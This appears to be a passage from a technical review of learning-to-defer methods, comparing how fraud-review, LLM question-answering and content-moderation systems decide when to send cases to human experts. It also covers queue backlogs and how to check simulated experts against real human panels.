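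The result changed when all the analysts were of one type. Each figure below averages four settings, with equal quotas and no absences.

| Pool | Rejection learning | Greedy | Optimised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 754 | 781 | 776 |
| Standard | 738 | 771 | 780 |
| Unfair to older applicants | 724 | 717 | 699 |
| Dependent on few features | 759 | 758 | 742 |
| Swayed by the model's score | 815 | 888 | 796 |

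The optimised method performed best in the last three pools. Among analysts swayed by the model, it led by about 30 points at a 50% deferral rate, but by only 3 and 8 points at 20%, which is within the variation between runs.

Alves and colleagues suggest that these analysts are easier to model because one feature dominates their decisions or they depend on fewer features. This is plausible, but the pools may also differ in how much choosing the right analyst for each case can improve results. If every analyst in a pool errs on the same cases, even a perfect expertise model can't improve on random assignment.

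The greedy and optimised methods can be compared more directly because they share an expertise model. Optimising the whole batch cut the loss by 92 points among analysts swayed by the model, but raised it by 9 among standard analysts. Optimising the allocation doesn't help if the predicted costs are wrong.

Most of the improvement came from using people at all, which cut the loss by about 160 points in the mixed pool. Raising the deferral rate from 20% to 50% reduced rejection learning's average loss only from 757 to 754, and the loss doesn't include the cost of the extra reviews.

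### How modelling the analysts can do worse than chance

An uninformative expertise model would assign cases more or less at random, so it should perform about as well as rejection learning. It can do worse only if its errors are systematic. Alves and colleagues suspect that the training data contained too few frauds, whether caught or missed, for good estimates. They also found that their methods mainly reduced wrongful refusals and caught fewer frauds.

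The simulated analysts could produce this pattern, because an analyst to whom an application looks honest is less likely to refuse it whether or not it is fraudulent. Suppose 3 in 100 applications of some kind are fraudulent, and they look honest to one analyst and suspicious to another:

| Who reviews the 100 applications | Wrongful refusals | Missed frauds | Total cost in missed frauds |
|---|---|---|---|
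| Analyst to whom they look honest (refuses 10% of honest applicants, misses 30% of frauds) | 9.7 | 0.9 | 1.41 |
| Analyst to whom they look suspicious (refuses 20%, misses 10%) | 19.4 | 0.3 | 1.32 |

Wrongful refusals are common, so the expertise model can learn which analysts make them. If it has seen too few frauds to learn which analysts miss them, it will prefer the first analyst, for a loss of 1.41, which is worse than the 1.37 from choosing at random. Quotas don't prevent this, because the system can still match each analyst with the applications that look most honest to that analyst.

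The same tendency made the outcome slightly fairer. Alves and colleagues measured fairness by dividing the lower of the two age groups' wrongful refusal rates by the higher, so 1 means equal treatment. In the mixed pool, the ratio was 0.33 for the model alone, 0.29 or 0.30 for rejection learning and between 0.32 and 0.37 for the optimised method. They conclude that the expertise model had learned that analysts wrongly refuse older applicants more often. Even at 0.37, honest applicants in the worse-treated group were refused nearly three times as often as those in the other group.

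### DeCCaF: six scenarios with nine analysts

In *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, the nine analysts and a second classifier split the applications that the fraud model flags. The second classifier is trained on flagged applications. The fraud model wrongly flags 5% of honest applicants in three of the six scenarios and 15% in the other three.

Each scenario has 25 variations, combining five random allocations of past reviews with five sets of quotas. The main comparison is with a one-vs-all method, which fits a separate expertise model for each analyst and assigns cases greedily. The table shows the average cost per 100 flagged applications, measured in missed frauds. The last column shows the number of variations in which DeCCaF beat one-vs-all.

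| Honest applicants flagged | Wrongful refusals equal to one missed fraud | Refuse all | Classifier alone | Random | One-vs-all | DeCCaF | DeCCaF's wins out of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 88 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 13 |
| 5% | 17.5 | 4.79 | 4.58 | 4.0 | 3.63 | 3.4 | 19 |
| 5% | 3.5 | 23.95 | 14.08 | 12.2 | 11.13 | 10.2 | 24 |
| 15% | 88 | 1.05 | 1.07 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.74 | 21 |
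| 15% | 17.5 | 5.27 | 4.01 | 3.5 | 3.55 | 3.19 | 25 |
| 15% | 3.5 | 26.36 | 6.93 | 6.0 | 5.23 | 4.85 | 24 |

The study reports an average cost reduction of 8.4% but doesn't name the baseline. The rounded figures in the table give average reductions of 8.8% against one-vs-all, 13% against random assignment and 25% against the classifier alone, so the 8.4% is probably relative to one-vs-all. Random assignment achieved between 45% and 94% of DeCCaF's reduction relative to the classifier. The simulated analysts were mostly better than the classifier by design, so this part of the reduction is weak evidence about deferral.

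The first scenario is inconclusive. DeCCaF beat random assignment in 14 of the 25 variations and one-vs-all in 13, about as many as expected by chance. When a missed fraud counts as much as 88 wrongful refusals, refusing any application with more than a 1.1% chance of fraud does less harm on average than accepting it. About 16% of the flagged applications in this scenario were fraudulent, so refusing was nearly always the better choice and there was little left to decide. One missed fraud per 100 applications also outweighed the harm of refusing all 100, so a few unlucky decisions could change the ranking.

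The DeCCaF paper concludes that modelling the analysts jointly is beneficial. But its joint model was only about as good as separate models at ranking each analyst's correct decisions above the wrong ones. In the two scenarios where a missed fraud counts as much as 3.5 wrongful refusals, the separate models were better calibrated, yet DeCCaF's total error, weighted this way, was still 7–8% lower. This suggests that much of the gain came from assigning the whole batch together.

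The designers also used less training data to repeat the two scenarios with the central cost ratio. Both methods did worse, but DeCCaF still matched or beat one-vs-all. A desk that trains on fewer than the 2,900 past decisions per analyst used in the main tests can therefore expect smaller savings.

### Gains from a poor expertise model

In both scenarios with the 88-to-1 cost ratio, the expertise models did worse than chance at ranking analysts' decisions by how likely they were to be correct. Given one correct and one wrong decision by the same analyst, the models rated the wrong one as more likely to be correct over half the time, after weighting for costs. DeCCaF still reduced costs by 15% compared with random assignment in one of these scenarios.

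The designers' explanation is that the system can still choose well which cases to give the classifier, because the classifier's own probabilities were reliable. Suppose one of ten applications must go to the classifier, which is 97% likely to be right on one of them and 70% likely on each of the others. The analysts are 85% likely to be right on each application. Giving the classifier its best case yields an expected 0.97 + 9 × 0.85 = 8.62 correct decisions, while giving it a random one yields 8.38. The system can make this gain without information about the analysts' individual strengths.

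There is another possibility. The ranking test compares different cases for the same analyst, but assignment depends on comparing analysts on the same case. A model can fail at one and succeed at the other:

| | Analyst A, true chance of being right | Analyst A, estimate | Analyst B, true chance of being right | Analyst B, estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Application 1 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
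| Application 2 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.70 |

The model wrongly predicts that each analyst will find application 1 easier, but it correctly predicts that A will do better than B on application 1 and that B will do better than A on application 2. If each analyst can take one case, it therefore picks the better allocation, with 1.50 expected correct decisions instead of 1.30. The study doesn't separate the effects of these two kinds of prediction, so the below-chance ranking is a reason for caution about the expertise model but doesn't invalidate the saving.

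### What 25 variations can establish

The designers tested significance by counting wins among the 25 variations as if each were an independent trial, although all 25 use the same nine analysts, classifier and test month. The variations show that the result holds when past reviews are allocated differently or the quotas change, but not that it would hold for another team of analysts.

The analysts keep the same feature weights in all six scenarios, so the study tests only nine ways of reading an application, not six independent teams. This is a serious gap because FiFAR's results changed with the type of analyst. Drawing a new team for each scenario would have been a stronger test and required only more computing time.

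The classifier's workload was also artificial. DeCCaF had to give it about a tenth of the flagged applications, the same as each analyst, so that the test measured how well the system modelled each of them. In practice, a classifier can take any number of cases at almost no cost. The results therefore show how to divide work when the shares are already fixed, but not how many flagged applications a bank should send to people.

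### Comparing the two settings

Several differences between the studies could explain their verdicts without either method being better.

| | FiFAR | DeCCaF |
|---|---|---|
| Team | 50 analysts of four types, or one type at a time | Nine analysts with the same feature weights throughout |
| Cases reviewed | 20% or 50% of all applications, after refusal of the 5% with the highest scores | Flagged applications only |
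| Share of reviewed cases that are fraudulent | A few per cent at most | About 16% or 7.5% |
| What the system decides | Which analyst gets each case | Which analyst gets each case, and which cases the classifier keeps |
| Random comparison | Cases shared among analysts | Cases shared among analysts and the classifier |

The number of frauds per analyst probably matters most. Each DeCCaF analyst had about 2,900 recorded decisions, roughly 330 of them on frauds at the lower level of flagging. If 50 analysts had shared the same total, each would have had about 520 decisions and 60 frauds. Sixty frauds is a small sample for learning how someone's misses depend on a dozen features, which fits the explanation Alves and colleagues give for their own result.

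DeCCaF also had an easier way to improve results, because it could choose which cases the classifier decided, while FiFAR's methods could only reassign cases among people. No test compared DeCCaF with rejection learning, the method that did best in FiFAR's mixed pool, so nobody knows whether DeCCaF would have beaten it.

FiFAR's optimised method is better designed than DeCCaF in one respect, because it adds up predicted costs and so avoids DeCCaF's problem with applications that have different amounts at stake. It still lost in the mixed pool, which suggests that the weakness was in the quality of the estimates rather than the assignment step.

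In both studies, modelling the analysts helped under some teams and costs but not others, so their conclusions also conflict less than they seem to. In DeCCaF's tests, the one-vs-all method did no better than random assignment in three of the six scenarios. In FiFAR's, the optimised method won in three of the four single-type pools. A bank can't tell from either study whether modelling its analysts would help, but it can run the same comparison on its own records, with random assignment as the baseline.

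### Sending unfamiliar cases straight to people

A later thesis from Lisbon, Pearson's *Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), adds another condition, which is whether new applications resemble the old ones. Pearson used the same bank data and the same kind of simulated analysts but altered a fifth of the test applications. At the highest setting, the program had a 50% chance of switching each categorical entry and added random errors of two standard deviations to the numbers.

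One of Pearson's systems uses *conformal prediction* to identify unfamiliar applications. It scores how closely past honest applications cluster around the new one, does the same for past fraudulent ones, and compares each score with a cut-off set from a separate month of data. If both scores fall below their cut-offs, the application goes to the available analyst with the best average record. The system handles the rest with ordinary one-vs-all learning to defer.

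The other system keeps a single deferral rule but makes its estimates more cautious on unfamiliar cases. If an application has a familiarity score of 0.2, the estimate for each analyst puts 20% of the weight on the case-specific prediction and 80% on that analyst's average accuracy. (The averaging is done on log-odds.)

The table gives costs per 100 flagged applications, with five analysts and a 40% deferral rate. Rejection learning here means sending the least familiar cases, rather than those with mid-range fraud scores, to randomly chosen analysts.

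| Alteration | Unfamiliar cases to people | Cautious estimates | Learning to defer | Rejection learning | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers only | 5.06 | 4.93 | 5.07 | 5.36 | 5.25 |
| Categories only | 4.81 | 4.80 | 5.07 | 5.23 | 5.31 |
| Low, all features | 5.18 | 5.17 | 5.55 | 5.39 | 5.70 |
| Medium, all features | 5.25 | 5.41 | 5.84 | 5.71 | 6.04 |
| High, all features | 4.83 | 5.48 | 5.89 | 5.75 | 6.08 |

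Sending unfamiliar cases straight to people cost 18% less than ordinary learning to defer under the heaviest alteration, and about the same when only the numbers changed. In Pearson's wider set of 500 scenarios, learning to defer beat rejection learning about 94% of the time under the three milder alterations when the deferral rate was 40% or 50%. Rejection learning won about 78% of the time under the two heavier ones. The journal version, *Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration* (Pearson, Alves and colleagues, 2026), argues that a system should switch between deferral policies according to its uncertainty instead of relying on one.

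Pearson drew five analysts from a pool of 15 for each run, so these results, unlike DeCCaF's, reflect some variation between teams. However, there were only five runs per setting. Scrambling an application also removes evidence the model needs, while the simulated analysts keep their built-in knowledge of the outcome, even though scrambling can change how often they err. A real analyst who received a form with half its entries switched would lose much of the evidence too.

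Random scrambling also produces odd combinations of features that are easy to spot. The system identified nearly all the altered applications under the heaviest alteration, which helps to explain why its cost was lower there than under the medium alteration. A new kind of fraud that imitates ordinary customers would look familiar, so the system would treat it as a routine case.

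## Deferral when cases wait in a queue

The batch quotas in the fraud benchmarks ignore how long cases wait. At a support desk or on a content-moderation team, cases arrive one at a time and each takes a while to review. A deferred case may have to wait behind earlier ones, and it makes later ones wait longer. The delay caused by deferring a case therefore depends on the *backlog*, the number of cases already waiting, so the same answer can be worth reviewing in a quiet hour but not in a busy one.

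### A threshold that falls as the backlog grows

In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Vasileios Saketos, William Réveillard and colleagues study a system in which human experts back up a large language model. In each round, at most one question arrives and the language model answers it. The system then either accepts the answer or sends the question to the experts' queue. This decision is based only on a confidence level and the length of the queue, not on the text of the question or answer. In the experiments, the language model answered each question many times, and the confidence level was the share of its answers that agreed with the most common one, a measure called *self-consistency*.

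The experts finish a random number of reviews between rounds. The cost of a round is

c_hold × B + c_exp × (1 if the system defers) + c_e × (1 if it accepts a wrong answer)

Here B is the number of cases waiting at the start of the round, c_hold is the cost of keeping one case waiting for one round, c_exp is the cost of a review, and c_e is the cost of a wrong answer. Waiting also counts while the experts clear the queue after the last round.

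If *h* is the chance that an answer is right, accepting it costs c_e × (1 − h) on average. Let M(b) be the full cost of deferring when *b* cases are already waiting, meaning the review itself plus all the extra waiting it causes. The best policy defers whenever

h < 1 − M(b) / c_e

Saketos and colleagues proved that M(b) never falls as the backlog grows, so the threshold never rises.

Suppose the penalty is 10 for a wrong answer, 1 for a review and 0.5 for each round of waiting. The experts have a 50% chance of finishing one review per round, so each review takes two rounds on average. In the final round, a case that joins the back of the queue delays no other cases, because no more questions will arrive. If one case is ahead of it, its own review is finished after four rounds on average. The first round adds no waiting penalty, because the experts get a chance to finish a review before the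 next penalty applies.

| Cases already waiting | Average rounds of waiting charged | Cost of deferring | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 + 1.5 = 2.5 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 5 | 1 + 2.5 = 3.5 | 0.65 |

Accepting an answer that is 70% reliable leads to an average loss of 3. The system should therefore defer the case when the queue is empty or holds one case, and accept the answer when two are waiting.

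Before the final round, a deferred case may still be in the queue when the next question arrives, which raises the cost of deferring. The system calculates this cost by working backwards from the final round. If a question arrives every round and every answer is 70% reliable, deferring in the second-to-last round costs 2 with an empty queue and 3.25 with one case waiting, so the thresholds for accepting an answer are 0.80 and 0.675. With one case waiting, the system should therefore accept a 70% reliable answer that it would defer one round later.

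Faster review greatly improved accuracy in a synthetic test where the language model alone was right about 68% of the time. As the chance of finishing a review in a round rose from 0.2 to 1, the average threshold rose from 0.27 to 0.875, and the share of questions answered correctly rose from 77% to 99%. When the experimenters raised the penalty for waiting from 0.005 to 0.5, with the penalty for a wrong answer set at 2, the system deferred 23% of questions instead of 50%, and accuracy fell from 91% to 81%. A desk would have to choose the waiting penalty itself, and it may be harder to estimate than the cost of a review.

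### Accepted answers are never checked

The threshold rule requires the true accuracy at each confidence level, which the system has to learn from the experts' reviews. Under *selective feedback*, the system learns whether an answer was right only if it deferred the question, so learning uses up scarce expert reviews. The feedback is also delayed until an expert reaches the case.

Suppose answers at one confidence level are right 60% of the time, and the system accepts answers without review when their estimated accuracy is above a threshold of 85%. There is a 36% chance that the first two answers reviewed are both right. A system that relies on the average of reviewed answers would then estimate the accuracy at 100% and accept every later answer at that level. The mistake could last indefinitely because no expert would see those answers. An estimate that is too low tends to correct itself,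 because the system keeps deferring answers and getting reviews.

The algorithm that Saketos and colleagues propose, KL-PBD, makes use of this difference. It acts on the lowest accuracy that is still plausible given the reviews so far. After N reviews in which a share *ĥ* of the answers were right, it uses the smallest *q* for which

N × kl(ĥ, q) ≤ log T + log log T

where T is the total number of rounds and

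kl(ĥ, q) = ĥ log(ĥ / q) + (1 − ĥ) log((1 − ĥ) / (1 − q))

measures how badly an accuracy of *q* would fit the reviews. With 100,000 rounds, two right answers out of two give an estimate of about 0.1% instead of 100%. The system would need 86 right answers in a row before it accepted one at a threshold of 0.85, which is practically impossible if the true accuracy is 60%. The caution has a price, though. If 95% of the reviewed answers are right, it still takes about 275 reviews to reach that threshold.

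KL-PBD takes the backlog into account when deciding whether to send an uncertain case to the experts. When a confidence level has no reviews yet, its estimated accuracy is zero. In the final round of the worked example, the system would defer such an answer with up to eight cases waiting but accept it with nine. These low estimates also exaggerate how much future questions will need the experts, so the system may save space in the queue by accepting an answer it should have deferred.

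*Regret* measures the total cost of having to learn. It is the expected extra cost compared with the best policy that knows every accuracy from the start and faces the same queue. Saketos and colleagues proved two limits on it for K confidence levels:

- **O(K log T / γ)** if every accuracy that differs from a threshold differs from it by at least γ. Going from 10,000 questions to 100,000 raises log T by only 25%.
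- **Õ(√(KT))** in the worst case, where accuracies may lie very close to a threshold. A hundred times as many questions then leads to roughly ten times as much regret.

O means "up to a constant factor", and Õ means "up to constant and logarithmic factors". Under both limits, the regret per question shrinks towards zero. Saketos and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can improve much on these growth rates in general.

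### Tests on maths and medical questions

The experiments used questions with known answers from GSM8K (school maths), NuminaMath (competition maths) and MedMCQA (multiple-choice questions from medical exams). Small Qwen language models answered each question 20 times. The penalty was 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for a review and 0.03 for a round of waiting. The queue held at most eight cases, and in each round there was a 35% chance that one review would be finished.

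The table gives the regret after 100,000 questions, averaged over 100 runs. A regret of 100 is as bad as 100 extra wrong answers. "Less cautious" is a version of KL-PBD with a smaller safety margin. "Ignores queue" uses the same smaller margin but gives every deferral a fixed penalty of 0.25, however many cases are waiting. "Trusts average" uses the average of the reviews so far. "Trusts score" does not use the reviews, and treats 80% agreement among the model's answers as an 80% chance that the answer is right.

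| Language model and questions | KL-PBD | Less cautious | Trusts average | Trusts score | Ignores queue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 100 | 35 | 426 | 256 | 71 |
| Qwen3-4B, NuminaMath | 424 | 108 | 1,057 | 232 | 4,985 |
| Qwen3-4B, MedMCQA | 100 | 40 | 2,237 | 2,579 | 5,248 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 288 | 94 | 1,468 | 146 | 2,228 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, NuminaMath | 452 | 159 | 1,264 | 529 | 21,540 |
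| Qwen3-0.6B, MedMCQA | 106 | 75 | 2,443 | 1,501 | 21,832 |

Learning from reviews helped most on the medical questions, where self-consistency was a poor guide to whether an answer was right. Even when all 20 answers agreed, the larger model was right only 79% of the time and the smaller one 68%. The self-consistency score was more informative on the maths questions, and simply trusting it beat KL-PBD in two of the four tests. When the score is well calibrated, the burden of KL-PBD's extra reviews can outweigh their benefit, even over 100,000 questions. The less cautious version did best in all six tests, although the regret limits above are for the original.

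The runs that relied on the average show how damaging selective feedback can be. With an even smaller model on NuminaMath, that system deferred 15% to 31% of questions, depending on chance, and its regret ranged from 11 to 10,658. Across all the models and question sets, the runs that deferred least had by far the most regret. One would expect this if a few lucky early reviews had stopped the system from checking.

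Accounting for the queue mattered only when reviews were slow. In another test with 50,000 medical questions, the less cautious version and its counterpart that ignores the queue both had a regret of 42 when the experts finished every review immediately. When the chance of finishing a review fell to 0.2 per round, the version that accounts for the queue had a regret of 36, while the one that ignores it had a regret of 8,605, or about one extra wrong answer for every six questions. Both use the same safety margin, so this is good evidence that accounting for the queue made the difference.

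These experiments used a simulated expert that returned the reference answer after a random delay. The questions came from the same collection throughout, so the language model's accuracy never changed. A real service would also have to handle new kinds of question.

### When a wrong decision stands during the wait

On a social network, the AI's decision on a post takes effect while the post waits for review. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, note that Facebook had about 15,000 reviewers for 60 billion posts a month, or four million posts each. In their model, the system keeps or removes each new post at once, decides whether to queue it for review, and chooses which waiting post the reviewers see next. A wrong decision does harm until a reviewer reverses it, and a review is useless if it comes after people have stopped viewing the post.

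Sending every post to review works poorly, and so does sending none. Suppose one post arrives per period and the reviewers can finish one every two periods. An ideal policy that reviewed half the posts without delay would halve the loss from the model's mistakes. If the system sends every post to review, the queue keeps growing until most posts expire before review, and the loss is at least two-thirds of what it would be with no reviews. A fixed cut-off can also fail, for the same reason as a fixed penalty for each deferral.

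Lykouris and Weng's rule, BACID, sends a post of type *k* to review if

β × r_k × ℓ_k ≥ Q_k

where r_k is the expected harm per period from the model's decision, ℓ_k is how long people will view the post and Q_k is the number of posts of that type already waiting. The weight β is 1 / √(K × ℓ_max), with K the number of types and ℓ_max the longest viewing time.

In an example with two types of post, each post is viewed for 100 periods and a wrong decision causes 1 unit of harm per period. Half the posts of the first type are harmful, so the left side is about 3.5 and a new post joins the queue when no more than three of its type are waiting. In the second type, 95% of posts are harmful, so the system removes them all and is wrong about 5% of them. The left side is then about 0.35, and a new post joins only when no others of its type are waiting. When a reviewer is free, the system multiplies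 the number of posts waiting by the review speed for each type, picks the type with the largest result, and starts with its oldest post.

In the worst case, the average gap between a policy with no reviews and the ideal policy grows in proportion to ℓ_max, while BACID's gap grows only with √ℓ_max. Unlike KL-PBD's regret per question, BACID's gap doesn't disappear with more data, because the ideal policy never has to wait for a review. The two sets of guarantees therefore can't show which algorithm is better.

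When the harm of each type of content is unknown, a system can deliberately overestimate the value of reviewing types it has little data on, but reviewers may still never see some types. Lykouris and Weng give an example of this in which half of text posts and 95% of videos are harmful, but people view videos for only 1/96 as long. The text queue is always longer, so the reviewers almost certainly never see a video. Without any video reviews, the system estimates the average harm of videos as zero and leaves them all online.

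The remedy is a separate queue that holds at most one post, which reviewers handle before anything else. A post can enter it only if the system can't yet tell whether posts of that type are harmful on average. This problem doesn't arise in the same way with KL-PBD, which has a single queue and doesn't choose the order of review. In its tests, the experts took cases in order of arrival.

A large platform has too many types of post to count each one separately. If nearly every type has an empty queue of its own, the system will send far too many posts to review. Lykouris and Weng solve this by grouping the types that take about the same time to review and counting each group together.

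### Experts who come and go

Lykouris and Weng let the number of reviewers change over time but treat them as interchangeable. The system in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* instead chooses among individual experts, whose availability and accuracy can both change. The chosen expert answers at once, so cases do not wait in a queue.

The system also gets more feedback. After each case, it learns whether its chosen option was right, even if that option was the model's own answer. It learns nothing about the options it didn't choose, so it sometimes tries one at random. In the version with the general guarantee, the chance of this is 10% at the 1,000th case and 1% at the millionth.

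Under some technical assumptions, the regret is of order T^(2/3), so a thousand times as many cases lead to about a hundred times as much regret. The paper also proves a slower growth rate, √T, for streams in which one option dominates on every case. This condition is very restrictive, because a single option must account for nearly all of a total that includes the probability of every category and, for each available expert, 1 minus that expert's cost. The category probabilities alone add up to 1, so no expert can account for more than half of the total. The condition can therefore hold only if one category is almost certain and the experts add almost nothing, in which case there is little reason to defer.

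In one test, the system sorted 100,000 news articles into four categories with the help of three simulated experts. At first, each expert was always right on two categories and guessed on the others. The system's accuracy kept rising even as the experts' availability and specialities changed.

The test with human labels kept both fixed and used the photographs and partly artificial experts described earlier. The system was right 65.2% of the time, compared with 61.5% for a simpler rule that deferred to a random expert whenever the model's confidence was below 50%. The system chose its experts well, since they were right on 43–45% of all the photographs but on 58–80% of the ones it sent them. However, it deferred about 95% of the photographs. At that rate, if one case arrived per round and the review desk could finish one every two rounds, the desk's backlog would grow by about 45 cases every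 100 rounds.

### If reviewers are sometimes wrong

Both queueing models assume that reviewers are always right. If a reviewer is right with probability *a*, the comparative rule with a consultation fee applies, with M(b) as the fee. In the final round, the system should then defer only when

h < a − M(b) / c_e

If the reviewer is right 90% of the time, the three thresholds in the worked example drop from 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 to 0.75, 0.65 and 0.55. The answer that is 70% reliable is then worth deferring only when the queue is empty. If reviewers hurry or tire when the backlog is long, the thresholds should fall more steeply as the queue grows.

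The system also counts every answer the reviewer changes as a correction, as happens with records copied from an analyst's decisions. Suppose each question has two possible answers, the language model is right on 930 of 1,000 questions, and the reviewer is right 90% of the time whatever the model answered.

| What happens to the 1,000 answers | Number |
|---|---|
| Reviewer corrects a wrong answer | 63 |
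| Reviewer replaces a right answer with a wrong one | 93 |
| Corrections counted by the system | 156 |

The system would estimate that a review saves 1.56 on average (0.156 × 10). That exceeds the 1.5 cost of deferring with an empty queue, so the system would defer. In fact, the reviews leave 30 fewer correct answers than before, and each deferral costs 1.8 more than accepting the model's answer. KL-PBD's caution does not prevent this error, because more reviews only make the wrong estimate more precise.

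The system's estimate of what a review saves is still accurate if reviewers miss some of the model's mistakes but never overturn a right answer, because every change they make is then a correction. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* avoids the problem by counting experts' errors as part of their cost, but its system learns the right answer after every deferral.

A desk could get a second opinion on a sample of the answers its reviewers changed. It wouldn't need to check the unchanged ones for this purpose, since those cases end the same way with or without a review. In the example, that leaves at most 156 answers in 1,000 to check, although the same busy reviewers would have to give the second opinions.

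## Testing simulated experts against real people

A bank that picks a deferral policy based on its results with simulated analysts assumes that the policy will also do well with real ones. The simulated analysts need to lead the bank to the right choice, but they don't need to seem human. Suppose two policies reach 93% and 91% accuracy in a simulation, but 89% and 87% with the bank's own analysts. The simulation overestimated both policies but identified the better one. If the model alone is right 90% of the time, though, the bank would have done better not to defer at all, even though both policies beat the model in the simulation.

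The simplest checks compare how often simulated and real reviewers make mistakes, and on which cases. Harder checks measure how consistently real people answer when they see the same case twice, and whether deferral methods rank in the same order when real answers replace the simulated ones.

### Mistakes in common with the model

A simulated expert's error rate needs to match real people's for each type of case as well as overall, because a rejector works by finding the cases on which the reviewer is better than the model. The simulated expert who knows five categories of photograph and guesses at the rest does not match crowd workers, whose accuracy varies far less between categories.

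A simulation can have the right average accuracy and still misjudge deferral if it puts the mistakes in the wrong places. Suppose the model is wrong on 15 cases in 100 and the reviewer is right on 80:

| | Reviewer errs independently of the model | The same cases are hard for both |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer right on the model's 15 mistakes | 12 (80%) | 6 (40%) |
| Reviewer right on the other 85 cases | 68 (80%) | 74 (87%) |
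| Reviewer right overall | 80 | 80 |
| Extra correct decisions from deferring the 15 mistakes and 15 other cases | 9 | 4 |

Deferral could correct at most 12 mistakes with the first reviewer and 6 with the second. In the second column, the model's errors and the reviewer's have a correlation of 0.42.

Real correlations may be lower. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reports a fact-checking experiment in which people and an AI gave probabilities to the same statements. The correlation between their probabilities was 0.20 for false statements and 0.13 for true ones. If errors in the example were correlated to that degree, the reviewer could recover 9 or 10 of the 15 mistakes. This estimate is rough, because correlations between probabilities can differ from correlations between errors.

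The usual ways of building simulated experts can understate or overstate how useful deferral is. If the expert is a second model that agrees too often with the main one, as Alves and colleagues feared, deferral looks less useful than it is. Simulating the expert's answers by randomly flipping the true ones makes deferral look too useful, unless flips are more likely on the cases the main model gets wrong. FiFAR's formula partly allows for this, because the model's score influences most of its simulated analysts.

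When a policy chooses which reviewer gets each case, the possible gain in accuracy depends on how often the reviewers make mistakes on the same cases. If two reviewers are each right 80% of the time and err independently, at least one of them is right on 96% of cases, so choosing well could raise accuracy from 80% to at most 96%. If they always err on the same cases, accuracy stays at 80% whichever reviewer the policy chooses.

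### Answering the same case twice

Suppose two fraud analysts are each right on 80 of 100 applications. The first is always right about the same 80 and wrong about the other 20, while the second has an 80% chance of being right on every application. If both reviewed all the applications again, the first would repeat every decision and the second would change 32% of them on average. A rejector could learn not to send the first analyst those 20 applications, but it couldn't learn which ones to keep from the second, who is equally likely to be wrong on any of them.

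Repeated readings therefore show how much a rejector could possibly learn about a reviewer. With two possible answers, if *a* is the reviewer's average accuracy and *D* is the share of answers that change on a second reading, then

variance of accuracy between cases = a × (1 − a) − D / 2

If *a* is 0.80 and *D* is 0.20, the variance in the reviewer's chance of being right between cases is 0.06, which is a standard deviation of about 24 percentage points. If a simulated expert with the same average accuracy changes far fewer answers than real reviewers do, its expertise is too easy to learn. The comparison works only if the real reviewers have forgotten the case by the second reading and nothing else has changed between the two readings.

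### What the real panels can test

Four public collections of human answers are large enough to be useful, but each has gaps:

| Panel | Cases | Reviewers | Answers per reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H photographs | 10,000 | 2,571 crowd workers | About 200 |
| Chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health | 4,374 | 22 readers | 2,350 for the reader in Hemmer and colleagues' tests |
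| Tweets marked for hate speech or offensive language | 1,471 | 170 crowd workers | About 87 |
| Collab-CXR chest X-rays | 324 | 227 radiologists | 50 or 60 different cases |

The first and third panels have many reviewers, but two workers chosen at random would have only about four photographs or five tweets in common, too few to tell whether they make the same mistakes. It is much easier to measure how often workers make the same mistakes on average, because ten answers to a tweet give 45 pairs to compare, or about 66,000 pairs in all. CIFAR-10H is also an easy task. At about 95% accuracy, a worker makes only about ten mistakes in 200 answers, too few to learn much about that person's weaknesses.

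Collab-CXR, the dataset from Moehring and colleagues, comes closest to professional work. Its radiologists reported probabilities for up to 104 conditions and said whether they would treat or follow up. Some read 60 cases in each of four sessions at least two weeks apart. Each time they saw a case, they had different information: the X-ray alone, or the X-ray with the patient's history, an AI's predictions or both. This design is good for measuring the effect of AI assistance, but a changed answer could reflect either the new information or the radiologist's inconsistency. Separating the two would require showing radiologists the same material twice.

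The reference answers came from five other specialists, who each read all 324 cases. They form a small but complete panel, but their answers also define the truth, so a tester would have to judge each specialist against the other four.

Tests with real experts often include too few cases to tell good policies apart. Suppose two policies differ by one percentage point in accuracy, and on 10% of cases one is right and the other wrong. It would take about 4,000 cases for the difference to reach twice its standard error. With 324 cases, the difference would have to be about 3.5 points. A team can save effort by collecting extra answers only for cases where the two policies would choose different decision-makers, since the rest can't affect the comparison.

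### Do the rankings carry over?

*Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* compares the same training losses on simulated experts and on human answers from CIFAR-10H. The table gives percentages for the most similar team sizes.

| Training loss | Accuracy, 16 simulated experts | Deferred | Accuracy, 20 human answers | Deferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupled | 91.9 | 4 | 96.1 | 47 |
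| One-vs-all | 89.0 | 17 | 95.6 | 67 |
| PiCCE | 86.0 | 37 | 95.3 | 60 |
| Asymmetric softmax | 82.7 | 34 | 94.9 | 100 |
| Softmax | 79.0 | 50 | 95.1 | 82 |
| Mao, Mohri and Zhong's loss | 70.3 | 100 | 94.8 | 100 |
| No deferral | 91.1 | 0 | 88.8 | 0 |

The methods rank in almost the same order, with only the two softmax losses changing places. But the gap between the best and worst methods shrinks from 21.6 percentage points to 1.3, while the human results vary by 0.2 to 0.5 points depending on which answers the experimenters drew. The human test therefore provides little evidence about the order in the middle of the table.

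With simulated experts, deferral did worse than the classifier alone under five of the six losses, but with human answers it beat the classifier by at least 6 points under all six. The best simulated expert was right only about 70% of the time and each additional one was a point worse than the last, whereas the people were more accurate than the classifier. Also, whenever a weaker simulated expert was right, all the stronger ones were too.

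Some of the change may come from differences in training rather than from the experts. The experimenters trained the whole network in the simulated test, but only a final layer on top of an already trained network in the human test. They also created the 20 human "experts" by drawing 20 answers at random for each photograph, so "expert 1" could be a different worker every time. A rejector could therefore learn which photographs people find easy, but not which person to ask.

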